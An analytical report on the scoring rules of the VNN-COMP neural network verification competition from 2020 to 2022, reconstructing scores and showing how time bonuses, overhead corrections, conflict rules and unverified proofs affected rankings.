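# Scoring rules of the VNN-COMP neural network verification competition and their effect on its rankings

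## How the competition turns answers into a ranking

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held yearly since 2020, is a contest between programs that try to prove or refute statements about how neural networks behave. Research groups enter the programs, and researchers and companies propose the problems. Since 2021 the organisers have run all the programs themselves, on rented cloud machines of about equal cost, and ranked them by points. Eleven teams entered thirteen programs in the latest edition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe in their 2026 report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

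Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) report in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that verification tools had become so numerous and specialised that practitioners struggled to choose one. A ranking helps them choose, but its usefulness depends on the scoring formula. α,β-CROWN has come first in every ranking so far. Lower down, the method of counting has sometimes decided the order, as when two tools shared third place in 2021. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) note in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that an alternative scoring scheme would have swapped the tools in fifth and sixth place, NNV and nnenum.

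### The task of a verifier

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and computes another list, such as a score for each possible label. Very small changes to the input can change the output a lot. Testing a network on many inputs therefore gives limited assurance, because it doesn't show what the network does on all the others.

A verifier is a program that tries to settle the matter for a whole region of inputs at once. It receives a network $N$, a set of permitted inputs $\phi$ (the pre-condition) and a set of acceptable outputs $\psi$ (the post-condition). It then tries to prove that

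$$\forall x:\; x \in \phi \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) \in \psi,$$

or else to produce a counterexample, meaning a permitted input whose output falls outside $\psi$. A network, a property of this form and a time limit together make up one instance.

The competition of 2021 had a set of instances about handwritten digits, which Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, list under the name mnistfc. Suppose that the image in one of them shows a 7. The network has two layers of 256 units and computes ten scores, one per digit, and the digit with the highest score is its answer. On the original image $x$ it answers correctly. The property states that it still answers 7 on every image $x'$ that differs from $x$ by at most 0.03 at each pixel:

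$$\arg\max_i N(x')_i = 7 \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x - x' \rVert_\infty \le 0.03.$$

The verifier has two minutes, which is far too little time to try every possible image. An image of this kind has 784 pixels, and each can become lighter or darker independently.

A benchmark is a set of related instances. The mnistfc benchmark has 90, one for each combination of fifteen images, three networks and two perturbation sizes. The time limit is two minutes per instance on the smallest network and five minutes on the other two, which adds up to exactly the six hours the organisers allow per benchmark.

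Each instance has four possible outcomes. The verifier may report that no permitted input violates the property, which is then *proven*, or that some permitted input does, which makes the property *falsified*. It may give up, crash or run out of time. It may also give a *wrong* answer, which the organisers determine, since the verifier reports wrong and right proofs in the same way. The result files use "unsat" for proven and "sat" for falsified because the problem file describes a counterexample, so "satisfiable" means that a counterexample exists.

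Some entrants are designed to produce only one of these outcomes. DNNF, a falsifier that took part in 2021, searches for counterexamples and never proves a property. It found 55 counterexamples that year. When such a search finds none, the instance stays unresolved because, as Brix and colleagues point out, a failed attack does not imply that the property holds.

### Checking the answers

A counterexample is easy to check. In the digit example, it is an image made up of 784 numbers. The organisers confirm that each number is within 0.03 of its value in the original image, then run the network once and look at which of the ten scores is highest. If it is not the score for 7, the property is false, however the tool found the image. Rounding errors complicate borderline cases.

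When a tool claims a proof, the organisers receive only the word "unsat" and a run-time, without a proof they can check. They could ask a second verifier to solve the same instance, but agreement between two tools is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the most successful ones use the same family of methods. They bound what each layer can output and split the problem into smaller ones where the bounds are too loose. In practice, the organisers discover a wrong proof when another tool finds a counterexample on the same instance.

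*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) credits a rival team, the developers of α,β-CROWN, with discovering one such error. They found that the competition version of Marabou was unsound on a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. Marabou translated these instances into problems for Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which could report "infeasible", amounting to a proof, on instances that were expected to have counterexamples.

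One way to test proofs more directly is to use instances whose answers are known beforehand. Edoardo Manino did this for the SAT ReLU benchmark by generating 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas and encoding them as networks. Ladner and colleagues still list using such known answers as ground truth among the things to explore, and they describe requiring verifiers to submit checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Of the 3,164 instances that α,β-CROWN solved in the main track of 2026, 1,982 were proofs, or 63% (own arithmetic from the published counts). Most of these count as correct because nobody has refuted them.

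### From points to places

The score has three layers. The lowest is the instance score. Since 2023, a tool has earned 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, lost 150 for a wrong one, and received 0 for no answer. In 2021 and 2022, speed also counted. Bak and colleagues give the scores for one instance from ACAS Xu, a benchmark of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The verifier nnenum proved the property in 6.4 seconds and received 12 points, Venus took 10.5 seconds and received 11, and three slower verifiers received only the 10 points for a correct answer.

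The organisers then add up a tool's instance scores over a benchmark, divide by the highest such sum that any tool reached there, and multiply by 100. The result is the benchmark score. The sum of the benchmark scores is the overall score, which fixes the rank. Write $p_{t,i}$ for the points of tool $t$ on instance $i$. Then, for a benchmark $b$,

$$P_{t,b} = \sum_{i \in b} p_{t,i}, \qquad B_{t,b} = 100 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\, P_{t,b})}{\max_u P_{u,b}}, \qquad S_t = \sum_b B_{t,b},$$

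where $u$ runs over all the tools and at least one of them has a positive total on $b$.

The written rules do not mention the zero in the middle expression, but the published results show it. On a 2021 benchmark called verivital, Marabou scored −2,260 points, and the table lists it at 0%. This floor at zero also applies in the overall ranking, since Marabou's percentages on the other six scored benchmarks it entered add up to 339.0, exactly its published overall score. The 2026 results also suggest a floor. A tool called Agate had 254 proofs and 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a counterexample. If each of the 955 drew the penalty, its total would be about −140,000 points (own arithmetic), but its overall score is 0.

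In a hypothetical example of the formula, three tools compete on a large benchmark with 100 instances and a small one with 10. All their answers are correct, and each earns 10 points. Tool C does not enter the small benchmark.

| Tool | Solved, large | Benchmark score, large | Solved, small | Benchmark score, small | Overall score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 88.9 | 5 | 62.5 | 151.4 | 2 |
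| B | 60 | 66.7 | 8 | 100.0 | 166.7 | 1 |
| C | 90 | 100.0 | did not enter | 0 | 100.0 | 3 |

C solves the most instances (90), followed by A (85) and B (68). The formula reverses this order. The small benchmark's ten instances together count as much as the large benchmark's hundred, so B's three extra solutions on the small benchmark (worth 37.5 points) outweigh A's twenty extra solutions on the large one (worth 22.2). C gets no points for the small benchmark because it skips it, and having the best result on the large one does not make up for this.

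If A gives one wrong answer on an instance it had left unsolved in the large benchmark, its total there falls from 800 to 650 points and its benchmark score from 88.9% to 72.2%. In the small benchmark, the same error reduces its total from 50 to −100 points. The floor sets its score to 0%, and A drops behind C to last place. A single error therefore lowers the score far more in a small benchmark. A second error there would not lower A's score further, because it is already 0%.

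Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) state in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* that the organisers intend every benchmark to have equal weight, whatever its number of instances. Their results include a real counterpart of tool C, FastBATLLNN, which is a verifier for one special network architecture. It entered the one benchmark built from such networks, scored the full 100.0 there and finished ninth of eleven. In their overview of the first three years, Brix and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking favours tools that support all the benchmarks. They think this usefully encourages developers to write general tools, but concede that it may deter new teams.

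Under this formula, overall scores are also not comparable between years, because the maximum is 100 times the number of scored benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won in 2021 with 779.7 out of a possible 800 on eight benchmarks, and in 2026 with 2344.0 on many more. A tool's score also depends on its competitors, since the best tool sets the divisor.

Entrants help choose the benchmarks. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes two tracks, each with its own overall score. A benchmark belongs to the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and to the extended track if it gets at least one vote but fewer than half. The organisers kept this arrangement in 2025 and 2026, and the places they print beside the tools' names in 2026 are from the regular track.

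### The rules from 2020 to 2026

VNN-COMP's 2020 call for participation announced a friendly competition without rankings. Teams ran their tools on their own, very different machines, so even the run-times were not comparable. The competition introduced points in 2021. Since then the organisers have kept the three layers but changed what goes into the lowest one and how they identify wrong answers.

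One of these rules corrects for start-up time. A verifier may need about five seconds to load its software libraries and reserve a graphics processor, which would make up most of the measured time on an instance that takes less than a second to solve. Müller and colleagues argue that in real use a tool starts once and then works through many instances, so the delay is a poor measure of its speed. The organisers therefore run every tool on trivial networks and take its shortest time there as its overhead. In 2026 this ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 for ACT. While there was a time bonus, subtracting the overhead could change which tool received it. Without a bonus, the overhead only affects how long a tool may run before the organisers stop it.

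| Edition and source | Proven | Falsified | Penalty | Time bonus | Use of overhead | How the organisers identify wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, VNN-COMP | no points | no points | none | none | none | no scoring |
| 2021, Bak and colleagues | 10 | 10; only 1 if random tests or a simple attack also succeed | −100 | +2 for the fastest tool, +1 for the second | subtraction from run-times | comparison between tools, by majority vote or by "odd one out" (a tool is wrong if it alone contradicts all the others); the benchmark tables use the latter |
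| 2022, Müller and colleagues | 10 | 10 | −100 | +2 and +1, as in 2021 | subtraction from run-times | if tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample; otherwise its answer is wrong |
| 2023, Brix and colleagues | 10 | 10 | −150 | none | adjustment of time limits only | as in 2022; the organisers ignore the output in the counterexample file and recompute it from the input |
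| 2024, Brix and colleagues | 10 | 10 | −150 | none | adjustment of time limits only | as in 2023 |
| 2025, Kaulen and colleagues | 10 | 10 | −150 | none | adjustment of time limits only | as in 2023 |
| 2026, Ladner and colleagues | 10 | 10 | −150 | none | adjustment of time limits only | as in 2023, but the counterexample must meet the specification exactly in a fixed software environment; if only its output misses, by at most 10⁻⁴, it earns full points but cannot refute another tool's proof |

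## 2020 and 2021: the first points table and a shared third place

Eight teams took part in the unranked 2020 edition, which had five benchmarks. On average, teams entered each tool in three of them. Brix and colleagues report that the teams' machines had between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 GB of memory. VNN-COMP's call for participation had mentioned a possible "best competition results" award, subject to sponsorship, but it described the event mainly as a way to share and standardize benchmarks.

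SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London that entered the verifiers Venus and VeriNet, wrote that both were among the top performers on several benchmarks. Nobody could have ranked the tools from such claims, because the tools ran on very different machines and most were absent from some benchmarks.

For 2021 the organisers aimed to compare tools on scalability and speed. They settled the rules in March, before the teams proposed their benchmarks in April and May, and then ran every tool themselves on rented machines that cost about three dollars an hour. Each team chose between a machine with 48 virtual processors and one with 8 virtual processors and a graphics processor (GPU). Twelve teams entered, and the organisers presented the results on 19 July.

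### Points, bonuses and ties

Under the rules that Bak and colleagues set out, a correct answer earned 10 points, or only 1 if it was a counterexample that random tests or a simple attack also found. A wrong answer carried a 100-point penalty. The fastest tool received 2 extra points and the second-fastest received 1. Besides the twelve teams' tools, the results include randgen, a baseline that runs random tests. It found 33 counterexamples across all the benchmarks, 28 of them on ACAS Xu.

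For the time bonus, the organisers count every run-time below 1.0 second after the overhead correction as exactly 1.0 second, and they treat times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal. Several tools can therefore count as fastest on the same instance and each receive the 2 points, so tiny differences do not decide the bonus. On easy instances, the bonus depends on whether a tool's corrected time is down to about one second, so the size of the correction matters.

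### Rebuilding a benchmark score

The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances. The best tool on it was nnenum, which proved 138 properties and falsified 47, for a total of 1,910 points. The published table does not break this total down, but the other columns make it possible to rebuild it. If randgen's 28 counterexamples mark the 1-point instances, 19 of nnenum's 47 falsified properties earned the full 10 points. The table also lists nnenum as fastest on 155 instances. This gives

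$$138 \times 10 + 19 \times 10 + 28 \times 1 + 155 \times 2 + 2 = 1910,$$

where the last 2 is an inference: it is what remains, and it fits two second places worth 1 point each.

The 1-point instances apparently carried no bonus, although the written rules give the fastest tool a bonus "for each solved instance". In the decomposition, nnenum's 155 first places and two second places add up to 157, which is also the number of its 10-point answers (138 + 19). The nn4sys benchmark, whose networks look up positions in a database, fits the same pattern. α,β-CROWN solved 75 of its instances and was fastest on 73, while randgen solved two. α,β-CROWN's published total of 878 points equals 73 × 12 + 2 × 1 (own arithmetic).

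On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN also proved 138 properties and falsified 47, so it presumably solved the same 185 instances as nnenum. Both tools had 1,598 points before the bonus. But α,β-CROWN was fastest on only 67 instances, and the bonus for these raised its total to 1,732 points, which gave it a benchmark score of 90.7% and sixth place. Two of the tools ahead of it solved fewer instances. Marabou came third with 183 and Venus fifth with 184.

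### The largest possible effect of the bonus

Take a tool that solves every solvable instance of a benchmark without an error but is never first or second. Let $h$ be the number of 10-point instances and $e$ the number of 1-point instances. The tool earns $10h + e$ points. A rival that solves the same instances and is always fastest earns $12h + e$. The slower tool's benchmark score is then

$$100 \cdot \frac{10h + e}{12h + e} \;\ge\; 100 \cdot \frac{10}{12} \approx 83.3.$$

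Slowness alone can lower a tool's score by at most 16.7 percentage points per benchmark. This limit holds only if 1-point instances earn no speed bonus. Read literally, the rules would give the fastest tool 3 points for an easy counterexample and a slow tool 1, so the slow tool could score far below 83.3% on a benchmark full of such instances.

On ACAS Xu, a tool with nnenum's answers and no bonus would have scored 83.7% (own arithmetic). VeriNet came close to this worst case on verivital, a benchmark of digit classifiers with pooling layers. It solved 58 of the 60 instances, as many as oval, a verifier from the University of Oxford. Each tool earned 580 points for its answers. VeriNet received no time bonus, while oval's time bonuses raised its total to 694.

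Over the eight scored benchmarks, the worst-case loss adds up to 133 points (own arithmetic), more than the 74.7 points between first and second place in the final table. The actual loss was smaller because no leading tool was slow on every benchmark. The winner, α,β-CROWN, received 100% on six benchmarks. It lost 20.3 of the possible 800 points on the other two, ACAS Xu and oval21, although it solved as many instances on each as the top-scoring tool.

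### ERAN's two start-up times

The organisers took a tool's shortest run-time over all its instances, including the trivial ones, as its startup overhead. For nnenum this was 1.0 second, so its time on one ACAS Xu instance went from 7.37 seconds to 6.37. Marabou's overhead was 0.2 seconds, oval's 5.1, α,β-CROWN's 6.1 and RPM's 52.2.

The method assumes that a tool always takes the same time to start. This was not true of ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois. Its developers had optimised it to skip the GPU on benchmarks that did not need it, so it started in 3.7 seconds without the GPU and 7.1 seconds with it. The organisers used the shortest start-up time and initially subtracted 3.7 seconds on every benchmark. This left 3.4 seconds of start-up time in ERAN's results on GPU benchmarks.

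According to *vnncomp2021 results*, the organisers' notes on their data and scoring scripts, they corrected this after the presentation, following feedback from tool authors. They added a second way of scoring that gives ERAN one overhead for the ACAS Xu and eran benchmarks and another for the rest. The final report includes both versions, as "Single Overhead" and "Multi-Overhead".

A 3.4-second difference in ERAN's overhead can change which tool is fastest on an instance. Suppose that oval takes 5.9 seconds in total and ERAN takes 7.9 seconds on its GPU. Subtracting oval's overhead of 5.1 seconds leaves 0.8 seconds, which the organisers count as 1.0. If ERAN's overhead is 7.1 seconds, its adjusted time is also 0.8 seconds, so the two tie and each receives 12 points. If ERAN's overhead is 3.7 seconds, its adjusted time is 4.2 seconds, and only oval is fastest.

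ERAN could then still earn the single point for second place, but the published totals suggest that it often got no bonus at all. On verivital, α,β-CROWN was fastest on 52 of the 60 instances, oval on 57 and ERAN on 56, so ties for first place were common. Yet the tools' totals allow for only three second-place bonuses on the entire benchmark (own arithmetic). When two or more tools tied for first place, the next tool apparently got no bonus. A few seconds of uncorrected start-up time could thus reduce a tool's bonus from 2 points to 0.

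This accounts for almost all of ERAN's loss. ERAN used the GPU on six of the eight scored benchmarks. Removing every bonus point it earned on those six, with the rest of the published tables unchanged, lowers its overall score from 643.4 to 582.3 (own arithmetic). The organisers' result with a single overhead is 581.1.

The correction also changed the scores of tools whose own times had stayed the same, such as VeriNet, which rose from 701.2 to 705.0. With its shorter times, ERAN probably took some bonus points from the leading tool on one or two benchmarks. That would lower the leader's total, which every tool's score is divided by to get its percentage. The same effect would explain why ERAN's published score of 581.1 is slightly below the 582.3 computed here.

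In November 2021, the AI Institute held a seminar at Stony Brook University, where Stanley Bak, one of the organisers, is based. The seminar's slides, *What Can we Prove About Neural Networks?* (2021), list the overhead measurement among the competition's challenges and leave open how to judge it fairly. Brix and colleagues, who include all three organisers of the 2021 edition, later conceded that the measurement is flawed, adds noise and can make up most of the evaluation time on easy instances.

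### Judging contradictory answers

The organisers had not expected to have to decide which tool was right when two disagreed. In 2021 a tool could report that a property was violated without providing a counterexample, so if one tool answered "holds" and another "violated", the organisers had no evidence for either answer.

The organisers considered two ways of resolving conflicts between tools' results. Under majority vote, the tools in the minority receive the penalty, and the organisers ignore the instance if there is a tie. Under "odd one out", a tool receives the penalty only if it disagrees with all the others. If there are at least two tools on each side, or if only two tools solved the instance and they disagree, the organisers ignore the instance and nobody gets points for it.

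Majority vote and odd one out give different scores only when the tools split unevenly with at least two on the smaller side. If three tools answer "holds" and two answer "violated", majority vote gives the three at least 10 points each and deducts 100 from each of the other two, while odd one out gives all five zero. If one tool contradicts four others, it loses 100 points under either method. If the tools split evenly, both methods discard the instance. The scoring scripts also have a third setting, which ignores every conflict.

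Neither method establishes which answer is correct, as Bak and colleagues acknowledge. If one verifier finds a real counterexample and two others wrongly report a proof because of bugs, the correct tool loses 100 points under both methods and each incorrect one gains at least 10. Votes are also not fully independent, since some entrants share code. Debona, for instance, is a modified copy of VeriNet. Shared code does not always lead to shared errors, though, as the organisers judged 14 of Debona's answers incorrect and none of VeriNet's.

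Under odd one out, 58 answers counted as incorrect: 26 from Marabou, 14 from Debona, 12 from NNV, five from NV.jl and one from Venus. None came from the four highest-ranked tools, so the choice of method could affect them only indirectly, for example by determining whether an instance counted or by changing the points of the tool that sets the divisor.

Discarded instances may also explain a discrepancy between an award and the final table. SAIL's *Verinet wins the Second Highest Score Award and is category winner* (2021), dated the day of the presentation, reports that VeriNet was the best tool on mnistfc. In the final report, α,β-CROWN leads this benchmark with 772 points to VeriNet's 716. Correcting ERAN's overhead cannot account for the change, because VeriNet holds 116 of the 120 bonus points possible for its 60 solved instances. Slower times for ERAN could have added at most 4 points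 to VeriNet's score and could not have lowered α,β-CROWN's.

A more likely cause is another correction in the organisers' notes. After the competition, they removed all of RPM's mnistfc results because RPM had a bug in reading that benchmark's property files. α,β-CROWN solved ten more mnistfc instances than VeriNet. If RPM had contradicted α,β-CROWN on instances that no other tool solved, the organisers would have ignored those instances as one-against-one conflicts. Five or six such instances would have been enough to put VeriNet ahead (own arithmetic). This is a conjecture, but it fits both results.

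### Two tables and a shared place

The two ways of measuring overhead led to two overall rankings.

| Tool | Overall score, single overhead | Overall score, multiple overheads |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 779.2 | 779.7 |
| VeriNet | 701.2 | 705.0 |
| oval | 582.0 | 581.8 |
| ERAN | 581.1 | 643.4 |
| Marabou | 335.3 | 339.0 |
| Debona | 201.9 | 201.9 |
| Venus | 189.2 | 189.2 |
| nnenum | 184.5 | 184.6 |
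| NNV | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| NV.jl | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| RPM | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DNNF | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| randgen | 1.9 | 1.9 |

With a single overhead, oval is third, 0.9 points ahead of ERAN. One additional 10-point answer is worth more than 0.9 points on every scored benchmark except ACAS Xu (own arithmetic), so a single conflict resolved differently could have reversed the order. The organisers report that their method of judging incorrect results did affect it. With multiple overheads, ERAN leads by 61.6 points, and the treatment of conflicts does not affect third place. The organisers awarded third place to both tools because the order depended on the overhead and the judging method.

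The version with multiple overheads is the better measurement because it subtracts from each run the start-up time of the mode ERAN used. By that measurement, ERAN alone was third. However, the organisers introduced the second overhead only after they had presented the results, and only for ERAN. Brix and colleagues later listed both tools as sharing third place out of twelve.

The choice of scored benchmarks also mattered. The organisers ran a ninth benchmark, cifar2020, but didn't count it towards the total because it was meant to show the field's progress. It combined two image networks from the 2020 competition with a new, larger one. On this benchmark, oval came first and ERAN reached 79.2% even with the corrected overhead. If it had counted, oval would have had 682.0 points with a single overhead and ERAN at most 660.3, so they would no longer have been nearly tied. With multiple overheads,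 ERAN would have stayed ahead by 722.6 to 681.8 (own arithmetic).

### The ranking without the bonus

If third place depended on a few seconds of start-up time, scoring without time should settle it. The rescoring below gives every solved instance 10 points, including those that originally earned only 1, with no time bonus. It keeps the penalty, the division by the best total and the floor at zero. None of the four leading tools gave an answer that the organisers judged incorrect, so for them only the number of solved instances matters. The table lists this number for each scored benchmark, with the recomputed benchmark score in brackets. All percentages and overall scores in the table were calculated for this report from the organisers' published counts.

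| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | ERAN | oval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 185 (100.0) | 185 (100.0) | 171 (92.4) | 185 (100.0) |
| cifar10-resnet | 58 (100.0) | 48 (82.8) | 43 (74.1) | did not enter (0) |
| eran | 61 (100.0) | 49 (80.3) | 47 (77.0) | 21 (34.4) |
| marabou-cifar10 | 53 (100.0) | 52 (98.1) | 52 (98.1) | 53 (100.0) |
| mnistfc | 70 (100.0) | 60 (85.7) | 56 (80.0) | 58 (82.9) |
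| nn4sys | 75 (100.0) | 71 (94.7) | 71 (94.7) | 60 (80.0) |
| oval21 | 14 (100.0) | 13 (92.9) | 8 (57.1) | 14 (100.0) |
| verivital | 60 (100.0) | 58 (96.7) | 58 (96.7) | 58 (96.7) |
| Overall score | 800.0 | 731.1 | 670.2 | 594.0 |

The first two places stay the same, and α,β-CROWN reaches the maximum score because no tool with a positive total solved more instances on any scored benchmark. ERAN is third, 76.2 points ahead of oval. The near-tie therefore depended on both the speed bonus and an overhead that was too small for ERAN's GPU runs. ERAN is clearly ahead if the overhead is corrected or if the bonus is removed, since the overhead does not enter the score without the bonus. The 1-point rule has little effect here, as keeping it and removing only the bonus changes the scores of ERAN and oval by less than 1.5 points each.

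On oval21, NNV has 16 proofs, two more than the 14 instances that α,β-CROWN and oval each solved. It also has two answers that the organisers judged incorrect, which make its total negative (−31 in the published table, −40 without the bonus), so that total cannot serve as the divisor. Ignoring the penalties and dividing by NNV's 16 would lower all four scores, to 787.5, 719.5, 663.1 and 581.5, but would not change their order.

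Together with the instances from cifar2020, the published counts add up to 766, 717, 656 and 636 solved instances for the four tools, which match the totals that Bak and colleagues give. But the tables do not identify the individual instances, so they cannot show how majority vote would have changed these numbers. Rescoring also leaves the tools' answers unchanged, but the teams had known about the bonus since March and had reason to tune their tools for quick answers. Without the bonus, some might have spent that effort on harder instances.

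The same rescoring does change the order further down the table. Debona was sixth with 201.9 points and Venus seventh with 189.2. Without the bonus and the 1-point rule, both have 199.9, and they differ by about a thousandth of a point. Debona's lead came from speed, since it was among the fastest on 39 instances of the eran benchmark and 47 of mnistfc.

The falsifier DNNF overtakes RPM by 42.9 to 38.9, because the 1-point rule had given it only a single point for each of 28 of the 41 properties it falsified on ACAS Xu. RPM had apparently found the same 28 easy counterexamples, but it also had 28 proofs at full value. NV.jl also passes NNV, by 59.5 to 56.4, but only with both changes together. All these tools are far behind the leaders and entered few of the benchmarks, so small differences in the formula can reorder them.

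ERAN has a better claim to third place than oval because it entered cifar10-resnet, which oval did not. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed this benchmark, which consists of image networks with connections that skip layers, to encourage tools for more general architectures. ERAN scored 74.1 points on it, which is nearly all of its 76.2-point lead without the bonus. On the seven benchmarks that both tools entered, ERAN has 596.1 points without the bonus and oval has 594.0. With the bonus and the corrected overhead, oval leads on these seven by 581.8 to 562.8 (own arithmetic). The two tools were about equally capable on the problems that both could handle, and oval was faster.

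## 2022: counterexamples must be shown and count in full

In 2022 the organisers stopped voting on contradictory answers and instead required a tool that reported a violation to save its counterexample to a file, in a format introduced that year. If tools disagreed, the organisers checked the file. If the counterexample was valid, every tool that had claimed a proof lost 100 points. If there was no valid counterexample, the tool that had reported the violation lost 100 points.

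The organisers also dropped the 1-point class for easy counterexamples, so every falsified instance earned the same 10 points as a proven one. They kept the 100-point penalty, the time bonus and the overhead correction, which Müller and colleagues defend because users normally analyse many instances without a restart. The correction strongly affected who received the bonus. Overheads ranged from 0.2 seconds for Marabou to 8.2 seconds for MN-BaB, a new verifier from ETH Zurich. On rl-benchmarks, a set of small control networks, MN-BaB was among the fastest tools on 288 of 296 instances, but with uncorrected times it would have been fastest on none.

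### The ranking

Eleven tools took part. The gap in the table is the distance to the next tool down, calculated for this report. The other numbers are the organisers' counts for the scored benchmarks.

| Rank | Tool | Overall score | Gap | Benchmarks | Proven | Falsified | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1274.9 | 257.4 | 13 | 723 | 227 | 1 |
| 2 | MN-BaB | 1017.5 | 125.1 | 13 | 585 | 227 | 0 |
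| 3 | VeriNet | 892.4 | 358.4 | 13 | 526 | 228 | 0 |
| 4 | nnenum | 534.0 | 125.6 | 9 | 319 | 196 | 0 |
| 5 | CGDTest | 408.4 | 9.4 | 12 | 304 | 101 | 41 |
| 6 | PeregriNN | 399.0 | 26.8 | 7 | 287 | 191 | 0 |
| 7 | Marabou | 372.2 | 149.3 | 6 | 302 | 148 | 1 |
| 8 | Debona | 222.9 | 122.9 | 5 | 203 | 138 | 0 |
| 9 | FastBATLLNN | 100.0 | 1.8 | 1 | 11 | 21 | 0 |
| 10 | VERAPAK | 98.2 | 69.1 | 3 | 111 | 6 | 5 |
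| 11 | AveriNN | 29.1 | – | 1 | 92 | 8 | 0 |

The first four places are far apart, but fifth to seventh are within 37 points of each other, and ninth and tenth are less than two points apart.

### A correct answer without a file

α,β-CROWN's only penalty was for a correct answer. On one instance of collins-rul-cnn, a benchmark of networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, it reported a violation and CGDTest reported a proof. No other tool solved the instance. The competition version of α,β-CROWN had not saved the counterexample, so it lost 100 points. Its developers supplied the counterexample after the scoring, which showed that they had been right.

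The organisers explain this in their report but did not change the score. With the file in place, α,β-CROWN would have scored 724 instead of 612 on the benchmark and 1290.3 overall (own arithmetic). CGDTest was not penalised for its false proof and apparently earned 12 points for it. Its published benchmark total of −984 equals 43 answers at 12 points each minus 15 penalties, but only 42 of those answers are counterexamples. The 12 points had no effect on its score because negative totals were raised to zero.

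VNN-COMP (2022) announced the top three in August and asked readers to help audit the results. The later entries on the same page, including the one for the finished report, mention no correction to the ranking.

Under either 2021 voting method, this instance would have been a one-to-one tie, and the organisers would have ignored it. The new rule requires evidence only for a reported violation, so a false proof can earn points if no other tool finds and saves the counterexample.

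### Would a vote have changed the result?

The published run-time table marks every penalty, which allows an estimate of what the old methods would have done. At least one tool received a penalty on 46 instances of the scored benchmarks (own count). The table does not record the answer behind each penalty, so the estimate assumes that the penalized tool contradicted the others.

A majority vote would have penalised the same tools on 44 of the 46 instances. The other two are one-against-one ties. One is the collins-rul-cnn instance, and the other is from vggnet16, a benchmark built on a large image network, where only α,β-CROWN contradicted CGDTest. Ignoring both instances would not have changed any tool's place in the ranking. The majority would never have outvoted a tool with a valid counterexample.

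The "odd one out" method, used for the final tables of 2021, would have changed the results slightly. On two instances, CGDTest and VERAPAK were both penalised, while at least three other tools had found counterexamples. Under odd one out, the organisers ignore an instance when at least two tools are in the minority, so both tools would have kept their 100 points. VERAPAK would then have had about 111 points and passed FastBATLLNN for ninth place (own arithmetic).

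The burden of proof therefore did little to the order of the tools in 2022.

### How a testing tool came fifth

The most surprising result in the ranking is that of CGDTest, from the University of Waterloo and the company Borealis AI. Its developers describe it as a testing algorithm that starts from a random input and changes it step by step, following the gradient of a loss function that reaches zero when the input meets all the constraints. By this description it is a falsifier, like DNNF, which came twelfth of thirteen in 2021, counting the random baseline.

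The new 10 points for easy counterexamples probably don't explain CGDTest's result. CGDTest found 101 counterexamples. Seven other tools found more, and VeriNet, a verifier, found the most. Of CGDTest's 405 credited answers, 304 were reported proofs.

Its points also came from benchmarks with few counterexamples. Four image benchmarks supplied 365.5 of its 408.4 points, and on these it had 214 credited proofs and 16 counterexamples:

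| Benchmark | Credited proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cifar100-tinyimagenet-resnet | 95 | 0 | 3 | 89.2 |
| cifar-biasfield | 71 | 0 | 1 | 99.3 |
| sri-resnet-a | 26 | 6 | 0 | 98.9 |
| sri-resnet-b | 22 | 10 | 0 | 78.2 |

The cifar100 benchmark has 98 instances and cifar-biasfield has 72, so CGDTest answered every instance of both. It received penalties on exactly the four instances for which other tools had counterexamples, as one would expect from a program that reports "unsat" whenever it fails to find a counterexample.

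The run-times support the same conclusion. On cifar-biasfield, every proof credited to CGDTest took between 3.1 and 3.7 seconds, while α,β-CROWN needed 257 seconds for one of the same instances. On mnist-fc, CGDTest's proofs all took between 7.6 and 8.9 seconds, whether the network had two layers or six. A search with a fixed budget would produce such times. Müller and colleagues do not explain the cause, but they note that CGDTest often claimed a property held when other tools had found counterexamples.

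It made another kind of error more often. Of its 41 penalties, 29 fell on instances that other tools had proven (own count), so it had presumably reported violations there without a valid counterexample. The other 12 fell on falsified instances.

### When guessing pays

Suppose that a tool answers "unsat" on every instance of a benchmark, and that other tools produce a counterexample on a share $q$ of them. Leaving the time bonus aside, it gains points on average if

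$$10(1-q) - 100q > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q < \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

On the cifar100 benchmark, $q$ was 3/98, or about 3%. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed all images that a standard attack could break. This was meant to make the benchmark hard, but it also left few instances that could expose a false proof. A program that immediately printed "unsat" on all 98 instances would have earned 95 × 12 − 3 × 100 = 840 points (own arithmetic), more than the 813 earned by α,β-CROWN, which came first.

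Brix and colleagues point out that nobody can show such behaviour to be unsound on a benchmark where no tool has found a counterexample. The 2022 competition had two such benchmarks, nn4sys and the image segmentation task carvana-unet. On carvana-unet, α,β-CROWN proved 39 of 72 properties. A tool that immediately answered "unsat" to all 72 would have earned 864 points. α,β-CROWN would then have been second-fastest, with 429 points, and its score would have fallen from 100% to about 50% (own arithmetic). Brix and colleagues suggest that a certain portion of every benchmark should have counterexamples, or that verifiers should produce checkable proofs.

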